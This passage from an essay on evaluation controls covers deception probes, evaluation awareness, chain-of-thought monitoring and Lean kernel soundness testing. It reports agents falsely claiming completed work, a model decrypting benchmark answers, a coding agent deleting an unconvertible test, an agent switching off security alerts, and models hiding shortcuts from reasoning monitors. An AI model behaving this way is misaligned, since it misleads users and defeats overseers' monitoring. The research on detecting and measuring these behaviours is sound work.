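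*Did you lie?* (2026) builds its training cases from short conversations. In each one, the model is told either to answer honestly or to lie, says which country a famous city is in, and then answers a question about whether it lied. The honest controls are correct answers to easy geography questions, which are very different from most of the honest text a model produces in use.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) has a better matched control. One of its test models has a hidden goal for customers on an enterprise plan but not for those on a free plan, so denying the goal is a lie on the enterprise plan and true on the free plan. A probe separated the lies from the model's honest answers about other things with an AUC of 0.997. For the true denials, the AUC was 0.745. A probe that responded only to lying would score close to 0.5 on the true denials, so this one probably also responds to the subject or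 wording of a denial. The large gap is still good evidence that it detects something about the lie.

A fuller set of honest controls would include fiction, jokes, role-play, honest mistakes and truthful answers given under pressure to lie. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses another good hard negative, a role-played character whose beliefs contradict the facts. The model says false things, but only because the user asked it to play that part.

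### High scores at strict thresholds

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and other apps. They put the agents under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or a notice threatening the agent's future, and used an AI judge to decide whether the agents' reports misled the user. One agent ran out of search requests and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted them all.

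They trained a probe to detect explicit false claims, using real runs and artificial pairs of honest and deceptive conversations. They tested it on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, and the AUC was 0.979. The detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed:

| Allowed false alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive runs detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
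| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |

The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms to be practical. If deception is rare, only the strictest thresholds matter, and there the probe missed most of the deceptive runs. The figures are imprecise because there were few deceptive runs. The 95% interval for the 18.9% figure is roughly 10% to 34%.

The allowed false-alarm rates are also per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm may be higher. A team that reviews whole runs needs to measure the rate per run. Gemini models produced the test runs, while the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. The results show that one model's activations can reveal deception in another model's transcript, but they don't directly measure how well a probe would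 work on the model doing the deceiving.

### Why one probe doesn't cover all deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUC ranged from 0.984, on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, to 0.374, on questions where the model knew the answer but had a reason to lie. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

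In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about safety problems as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified the answer correctly.

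Researchers trained 16 probes, each for a different kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the higher figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing how well it did. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721. In a fairer test of specialised probes, they created new data for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. They recommend that an organisation first decide which kinds of deception it most needs to catch.

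Positive controls therefore need separate families too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports lie detectors with overall AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98. When it splits the lies by origin, the AUC is 0.90 to 1.00 for lies the model was told to tell, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for lies it told without instruction. A safety team probably cares most about the uninstructed lies, and the overall AUC almost completely hides how badly the detectors do on them.

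### Three pitfalls of negative controls

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) argues that convincing results from generative AI are weak evidence until someone uses negative controls to measure how often equally convincing results appear when the claim is false. It describes three ways the controls can fail.

A clean control may be impossible to build when the features a check uses are effects of the target property. Suppose a lie detector measures sweating, and lying makes people sweat. An honest person who sweats just as much must be sweating for another reason, such as fear, so the control differs from the liar in more than honesty. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls and estimating a limit on the false-acceptance rate from how well the controls agree.

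**A badly designed control can make a test too easy.** Some researchers use brain scans to try to reconstruct what a person is seeing. They may test a reconstruction by asking whether it better matches the picture the person saw or a decoy. If the person saw a dog and the decoy is a car, a reconstruction that looks like any animal will pass, even if the scan revealed nothing else about the dog. Decoys from the same category make the test harder to pass.

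**A false-acceptance rate is specific to the set of negatives used to measure it.** The planet detector's rate for catalogued binaries was very different from its rate for rejected candidates. The rate can also change when a detector is tested on data about new people instead of new data about the same people, or on a kind of case that was absent from training. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend stating which negatives and which level of testing produced the rate.

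They also recommend running the controls through the whole procedure, including any step where researchers choose their best result. Suppose one analysis of meaningless data looks convincing 2% of the time. If researchers try 20 independent analyses and report the best, it will look convincing about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98^20). Running the controls through only one analysis would miss this increase.

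### Controls with one deliberate flaw

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, offer a practical way to build families of controls. Their benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, tests whether an AI system can decide which findings from brain scans deserve to be reported. It includes 150 negative controls, each based on an ordinary study design with one deliberate flaw:

| Flaw | Controls |
|---|---|
| The groups came mostly from different scanning sites | 42 |
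| The researchers ran many tests and reported a significant one without correction | 42 |
| The group labels were shuffled at random | 42 |
| The study was too small | 21 |
| The result failed to appear in a second set of people | 3 |

If most patients were scanned at one hospital and most healthy people at another, a difference between the scanners can look like an effect of the disease. The four comparison methods, which included judgements by language models, accepted 23% to 38% of all controls but 79% to 100% of those with this problem. The language models accepted many of these even though their evidence showed how strongly site was related to group.

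The separate figures locate the problem much better than the overall ones. A method that accepted every control with this flaw and rejected all the others would accept 42 of the 150 controls, an overall rate of 28%. If the benchmark had left this family out, the same method would have scored a perfect 0%.

Wei and colleagues' own system, CONFIRM, applies fixed rules to an analysis plan written before anyone sees the results. It accepted at most 3% of the controls. Its strictest version accepted none, but it accepted only 41% of the 51 claims that published research supports. Some of those rejections may be justified, because 87% of the supported claims it rejected failed to replicate in the independent data.

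The perfect score on the controls mainly shows that CONFIRM's rules work as intended, because Wei and colleagues designed the controls around the flaws those rules are meant to detect. One of the five rules, which checks whether reasonable alternative analyses agree, has no family of controls of its own, and the family for failed replication has only three members. The benchmark also contains 19 claims that published research doesn't support and that were not designed around the rules. The strictest version of CONFIRM accepted two of them.

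## Testing AI models that may behave differently outside the test

An AI developer tests a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. That prediction can fail even if the grader makes none of the errors that auditors found in coding benchmarks. Two models may get the same score by following different rules, which may give different answers on cases the test doesn't include. A model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Training can also remove the signs of a fault where the developer looks for them without removing the fault.

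### Equal scores from different rules

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed the tests, but it no longer saved anything. The values in the test data followed a pattern, so the program calculated each one when it was requested. Its answers on that data matched those of a working database. A test with random values would have exposed the problem immediately.

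Machine learning can produce such shortcuts without anyone writing them. OpenAI cites a classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the features of a disease. If one hospital treats far more patients with the disease, knowing where an X-ray was taken helps predict the diagnosis, and the classifier will also do well on new X-rays from the same hospitals. Testing it on X-rays from a hospital that wasn't in the training data would show the problem.

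D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic, in which the early growth rate depends only on a difference:

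early growth rate = infection rate − recovery rate

Suppose cases are growing by about 10% a day. Both of these versions fit the early data equally well:

| Version | Infection rate per day | Recovery rate per day | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5% |

The share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is the ratio of the two rates. R is 2 in version A and 1.2 in version B, so the share infected at the peak, which a hospital needs to know, differs tenfold between them. More case counts from the first weeks would barely help to choose between the versions. Finding out how long people stay infectious would settle it, because the average is ten days in version A and two in version B.

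Neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so there are far more ways for them to perform equally well on a test and behave differently outside it. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values and the order of the training data. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated images. The same happened with a system that diagnoses eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera not used in training.

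Developers can train several copies of a model, run them on unusual inputs and look for disagreement. If two copies give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the standard test did not reveal the error. The method is too expensive for the largest models because it requires training them several times. It also misses any shortcut that all the copies share. For example, if hospital identity is the easiest clue to learn, every copy will probably learn it.

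### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied for first on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Graders at Epoch marked the work by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

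These two models come from different companies, so they aren't a strict case of underspecification, in which one procedure has many possible outcomes. The lesson for a buyer is the same, because a buyer would have had no reason to prefer either model based on the index. The result also depends on one organisation's work and its graders' taste, so another employer might find a smaller gap or a gap in the other direction.

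The research tasks showed weaknesses that a benchmark with short, fixed answers can easily miss. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A company that saved money by having a model do the grading might therefore have missed much of the shortfall.

### Failures that a good average hides

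Part of the gap may come from the index. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch splits the scores of two slightly older models by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Someone choosing a model to write software would pick the wrong one if they went by the overall score.

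Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern with different tasks and a newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on their benchmark of 11 fields but did badly in software engineering. The benchmark has 206 tasks, about 19 per field. If each task were scored pass or fail, a score of 50% on 19 tasks would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, so small differences within a field mean little.

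Unlabelled subgroups are more dangerous than subject areas, which are at least easy to list. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but many patients in the test set had already been treated with a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 for those patients and 0.77 for patients without a drain, so the classifier did worse on the people who still needed a diagnosis.

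The dataset had no label for drains, so a radiologist had to add it before anyone could calculate the two figures. Labelling everything that might matter is impossible. It takes less work to start by collecting the cases a model got wrong and looking for what they have in common. This works best if the errors cluster in a recognisable group, as they did here, and if the test set contains enough of that group to produce several errors.

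### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the classifiers above, language models can react to being tested, because their training data includes a lot of text about AI benchmarks and they can often detect when they are in one. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

A clear example is Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Passing this way takes considerable skill, but a user who wants a web search can't expect that skill to help.

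In safety tests, recognition can do more damage. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability q in any run where it doesn't recognise a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of n test runs, the chance that it passes them all is:

P(pass given unsafe) = (1 − q)^(n(1 − r))

Suppose an unsafe model passes every run it recognises as a test and fails each other run with probability q = 20%. If it recognises none of 100 runs, it is practically certain to fail at least once. If it recognises 90, only ten runs can expose it, and it passes all 100 with a probability of about 11%. If it recognises 98, that probability rises to 64%. The developer can then truthfully report 100 runs without a failure, but if a safe model always passes, this result favours the safe model over the unsafe one by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

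A model can also look less safe in tests than in production, meaning real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI, using long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in these tests than on similar decisions in production.

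They then looked at what the models wrote about the purpose of each test. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps. With only six models, that association is weak evidence by itself. The tests may also have been harder than the production decisions they resembled.

An experiment gave better evidence. Hsu and Arnesen kept the test the same and changed what they told the agent about it. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective, or an incorrect one, moved the success rate a long way in opposite directions. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, gives the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol:

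| What the model was told the test checks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings | 92% |
| Whether it resists prompt injection | 18% |

*Prompt injection* is the attack with planted instructions described earlier. A likely explanation for the 18% is that a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a real warning for one and ignores it. Ignoring the text is an error in this test, although it would be right in a prompt injection test.

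The experiment shows that the model's score depends heavily on what it treats as the test's purpose, which makes a single "safety" score hard to interpret. However, the 74-point difference doesn't measure how much an ordinary test is distorted by what the model infers on its own. An explicit statement from the developer is a stronger cue than an inference, and telling a model that the test checks respect for warnings nearly gives it the answer.

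One possible cause is what OpenAI's researchers call *reward-seeking*, where a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. But Hsu and Arnesen's result doesn't require reward-seeking, because a model that simply tries to do what the user wants could also change its behaviour when told the purpose of a task, as an employee would.

Other evidence points in the more worrying direction, that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Models showed more covert harmful behaviour when their awareness of being tested was reduced, and less when it was increased. Because the effect can go either way, developers can't correct for it by a fixed amount. They have to measure it for each model and each kind of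 test.

Counting how often models recognise a test doesn't measure how that recognition affects their behaviour. In its safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for test awareness with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge found that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. The model might also have made the same choice without recognising the test.

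Counting only explicit remarks such as "this is a test" would miss some of the problem. OpenAI uses *metagaming* for any reasoning about oversight or feedback that is not part of the task's scenario. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use. Hobbhahn describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

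A developer can look for these effects by running the same cases unchanged, with an announcement that they are a test, and with different stated objectives. If the results barely change, recognising the test probably matters little for that set of cases, but if they change as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's did, the original score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in service.

### Tests drawn from real use

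Making a test more realistic is difficult because newer models are better at detecting artificial details. Brinsa notes OpenAI's observation that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness, so a set-up that fooled one generation may not fool the next.

*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an alternative from OpenAI that starts from real conversations. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one and let the new model continue from there. They can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave if released. The method is meant to help with three problems with invented tests: they leave out situations that occur in use, they contain the wrong mix of situations, and models recognise them as tests.

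It can't completely remove the third problem. An agent in a simulation needs simulated tools, whose outputs may look wrong. Even real work can look staged to a model when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it.

Old conversations also reflect what people asked an old model to do. Users give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, which past conversations don't include. The method is therefore most trustworthy for a small upgrade and least trustworthy for a model with new abilities, even though developers most need a forecast for such a model.

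The choice of conversations also affects what a test can measure. OpenAI built one set of tests for GPT-5.6 around difficult production cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a set is good for comparing models or finding weaknesses, but estimating how often users will encounter a failure requires a sample that reflects actual use.

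Real incidents are another source of hard cases, and can suggest tests that nobody would have invented. Brinsa mentions an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took this to include notifications from the monitoring system. After a different group of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long tasks and built tests from the failures. Improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is unusually direct evidence that test results predict behaviour in production, although a set built from past incidents doesn't cover failures that haven't happened yet.

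Outsiders have little chance to check this, because users' conversations are private and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share them with independent researchers. Customers and regulators therefore have to trust the company's own account of the most informative tests.

Public data can fill part of the gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and the traffic of the research group Transluce. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it couldn't convert and announced that the conversion was complete. At 2%, 8,600 sessions contain about 170 examples of each behavior, which is plenty to study. Something that happens once in 100,000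 sessions would probably not appear. People who make their coding sessions public may also use agents differently from a bank or a hospital.

### Faults that move out of sight

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour that the final answer doesn't show. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which OpenAI looked for cases where a model ended its tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

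A developer who finds shortcuts in a model's reasoning may want to remove them by penalising any reasoning that mentions them. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. Training rewards both equally, and no longer mentioning them is often the smaller change.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

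If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start the run would have produced:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have reported a fall of about 10% while the actual number of shortcuts rose by about a quarter. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a fall of 61%. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have become about four times as common.

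In a similar Google run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty probably caused the change, rather than training alone. The run was small and wasn't part of any product, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. OpenAI's earlier study found a similar effect. When its researchers penalised a model's reasoning, cheating became less common but continued, and the model stopped writing about it.

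Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it also examined the solutions. In general, developers can expose a fault that has moved by measuring the outcome somewhere the training didn't touch. For a coding model, they could keep some tests out of training or have an engineer read a sample of the finished code. A new measure can fail in the same way once developers train against it, so they have to keep at least one out of training permanently. Screening the training data also has limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

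The same problem makes it hard to interpret a drop in how often a model mentions being tested. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that this is "not an unambiguous improvement on its own". The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise as many but write about it less often. Examining the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, could help distinguish between these explanations.

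Reasoning can also become less informative even when nobody penalises it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning, improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some design changes. The second, controlling what appears in the reasoning, can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. Both measures are indirect, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. OpenAI nevertheless expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

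Few developers measured the second ability until recently. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model in the comparison, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for that control didn't exist yet.

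## Testing proof checkers with invalid proofs

A proof checker is easier to test than a language model. It can't recognise a test and change its behaviour, and the rules it should apply are precise, so an expert can usually be certain whether it should accept a given proof. A false acceptance is also unusually harmful, because people treat a proof checker's acceptance as conclusive. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to run checkers on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

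### What a kernel does

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a person or an AI model writes a proof in a fairly readable language. Lean's elaborator translates it into one long, fully explicit expression, which the kernel then checks.

Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking types. A type describes what kind of thing an expression is. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 as a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the operations this takes, which include simplifying expressions, deciding whether two expressions count as equal, and checking any new data types the user has defined.

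The elaborator can have bugs without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel should reject any bad expression the elaborator produces. A fault that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof is called a *soundness bug*. It is usually demonstrated with a proof of False, a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of anything.

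Ordinary use rarely exposes a soundness bug, which lets a proof checker accept an invalid proof. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, has about 2.5 million lines, but its proofs are meant to be valid, so a checker that accepted every proof would accept all of them. To test whether a kernel, the core program that checks proofs, rejects invalid ones, its developers need to run it on invalid proofs. Even a flawless kernel shows only that a proof matches its formal statement, which could still be vacuous because its assumptions can never all be true.

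### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of programs that check Lean proofs. Anyone can write such a checker, because Lean can export a finished proof to a file. The Arena runs each checker on invalid proofs (negative controls) and valid proofs (positive controls). A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it doesn't support, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined.

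It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by their speed on Mathlib. Late November's results covered 36 checkers, including these:

| Checker | 97 invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | 150 valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 |
| nanoda | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 |
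| con-leche | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 |
| lean4lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 |
| metalean-fast | 89 / 5 / 3 | 146 / 1 / 3 |

Lean Kernel Arena has also run a single-command checker that rejects every input. According to the Arena's *Checker "always-reject"*, it rejected all 42 invalid proofs and accepted none of the 94 valid ones. It scored perfectly on soundness, and only the valid proofs, which served as positive controls, showed that it was useless.

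Under the ranking rules, this checker would have placed above nine of the 36 real checkers if someone had entered it in late November, because each of those nine accepted at least one invalid proof. One of them, tenet-jvm, accepted 149 of the 150 valid proofs and only one invalid one. A checker that declined every test would have placed higher still, above lean4lean, which can check all of Mathlib but wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. Ranking by false acceptances first makes sense for people worried about false theorems, but readers need to look at all the columns.

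Most of the original 42 invalid proofs came from a tutorial for people writing new checkers. Each breaks one basic rule. In one, the type of a definition doesn't match its value, and in another, two definitions have the same name. The set also included a regression test, which checks that a past bug hasn't returned. This one was for a bug that made the official kernel corrupt its own memory when a constant came with the wrong number of parameters.

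By late November 2026 the invalid set had grown to 97 tests, though not every early test stayed in it. Two of the original 42 were called etaRuleK and etaCtor, and tests with almost the same names are now in a group of 30 that have no expected outcome. The Arena describes this group as corner cases that aren't known to affect soundness. Lean's released kernel rejects the etaCtor case and the newer development version accepts it, so the case is unsuitable as a negative control.

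A reported rejection may also be a crash or some other failure. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena can't tell whether nanoda rejected a proof or failed in some other way, and reports both as rejections. A crash does keep a bad proof out, but it is little evidence that the relevant rule works, just as the crashing mutants in jsoup were little evidence of the quality of its tests.

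### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The file contained no "sorry", the placeholder that Lean allows in unfinished proofs, so it looked complete. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repaired version the same day.

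Four days later, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The missing check concerned *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways to build its members. It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees, so "family tree" appears inside "list".

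The kernel handles a nested type by generating a simpler helper type and checking that. If none of a type's building rules used one of its parameters, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the type of the argument supplied for it. An expression that broke the typing rules could therefore be used as the argument and lead to a proof of False.

A test could reach this code without meeting the infection condition for exposing a fault. Ordinary nested types gave the right result because their parameters were either in use or correctly filled in. Normal Lean files couldn't trigger the bug either, since the elaborator checks the same parameters. To trigger it, somebody had to bypass the elaborator by sending the definition to the kernel with a *metaprogram*, a program that builds Lean code.

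### How a second checker accepted the same file

Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with at least one other program, in case the kernel has a bug. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

The cause was an unrelated bug in how nanoda checked projections, which are expressions that pick one field out of a structure, such as the first number in a pair. nanoda did check the parameter that the Lean kernel skipped, but it didn't verify the name of the type that a projection's field was supposed to come from. The file placed a faulty projection where the Lean kernel checked nothing, so the projection got past both programs.

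Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation for the timing: models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel "still works", because the file needed a different bug in each of two programs. An honest mistake in a proof is extremely unlikely to trigger both bugs at once, but someone trying to get a false theorem accepted can search for each bug separately and then combine them. Against such a person, a second checker adds the work of finding a second bug, and an out-of-date checker may add almost none, because its bugs are already public.

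### Would the Arena have caught it?

The Arena's late-November list of tests includes one called nested-unused-param, which closely matches the July bug. The early list has no test by that name, and none of its 42 invalid proofs has "nested" in its name. De Moura wrote on 1 August that the developers had added regression tests for the exploit to the Arena, so this test was almost certainly added after the exploit. Lean's kernel and nanoda both now reject it.

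The tutorial tests broke the rules for inductive types in many ways, such as giving a type too few parameters, but none combined nesting with an unused parameter, so a kernel with the July bug could have done very well on the early set.

Perfect scores on the later set are also weaker evidence of correctness than they seem. When someone finds a bug in the official kernel, its developers fix it and may add a test for that bug, which the repaired kernel passes by design. Its score of 97 out of 97 is good evidence that the known bugs haven't come back, but much weaker evidence that there are no others. The same tests are more informative about a new kernel, because it hasn't already been corrected to pass them.

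### One weak family behind a good score

The Arena's table also shows how an overall score can hide a weak family of cases, as it did for the detectors. The checker metalean-fast accepted five of the 97 invalid proofs, or about 5%. Splitting the tests by whether their names mention nesting gives a very different picture:

| Invalid proofs | Rejected | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with "nested" in the name | 0 | 5 | 0 |
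| 92 others | 89 | 0 | 3 |

The checker accepted all five invalid proofs in the first family, including the one for the July bug, and none in the second. A related checker, metalean-slow, accepted four of those five and declined the fifth.

Five tests are too few to estimate how often metalean-fast would accept other invalid nested types. They also weren't chosen at random, because such tests often imitate faults that real kernels have had. Unlike the 5% figure, though, the pattern shows metalean-fast's author where to look.

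Developers could build more families of invalid proofs by taking a valid proof for each feature of the kernel and breaking one rule in it, much as NeuroClaimBench did with brain-scan studies. The results should list any family with no tests as untested, because an overall score of 100% would otherwise hide the gap.

The other checkers' mistakes are more scattered. rpylean accepted four invalid proofs: one with the wrong number of parameters, one with forged information about a data type, one with a bad projection and one with a nested type. vow-lean-kernel accepted two in late November, one involving nesting and one with an undeclared universe (a level in Lean's hierarchy of types). Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the same version as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", meaning that its design should rule out false acceptances.

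### Other faults in kernels

The July bug was one of several that people found in 2026. Six days before it was fixed, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was less serious because exploiting it required running a hostile metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. It also didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, whereas the July bug did because the bad proof survived export to a file.

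Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and found more programming mistakes. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported fixes for three soundness issues found by adversarial testing with AI.

The Lean Language Reference describes two further bugs that are easy to imagine in other kinds of software. In the first, the kernel had to decide whether a type was a proposition, because Lean restricts what a proof may reveal. If the kernel couldn't simplify the type far enough to tell, the function returned "no" instead of stopping with an error. The kernel then skipped a safeguard that applies only to propositions, and a suitable proof could derive False. Tests with a clear yes or no answer would never expose this fault, because it appears only when the function can't decide.

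The second involved a shortcut meant to save time. Deciding whether two expressions are equal can be slow, so the kernel stored its successful comparisons in groups. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it put all three in one group and could treat A and C as equal without comparing them. This is safe only if comparing A and C directly would give the same answer, and in Lean it doesn't always. Testing each comparison separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it depends on what the kernel has compared before.

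Breitner says that bug reports rose in 2026, partly because AI models are good at finding bugs. In the years before that, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean. That record now seems weaker evidence that Lean is sound, since some of the faults may have been there all along. Breitner also addresses the fear that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might secretly exploit a kernel bug instead, and reports no case of an agent trying this without being asked.

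### Several kernels or a smaller one?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the July event. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he questions why a kernel should contain code for nested inductive types at all.

Isabelle and the related HOL systems start from a few basic axioms and build everything else from them. Suppose a user wants to define the even numbers as 0 and anything that is two more than an even number. Isabelle can turn this into an operation on sets:

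F(S) = {0} ∪ {n + 2 : n is in S}

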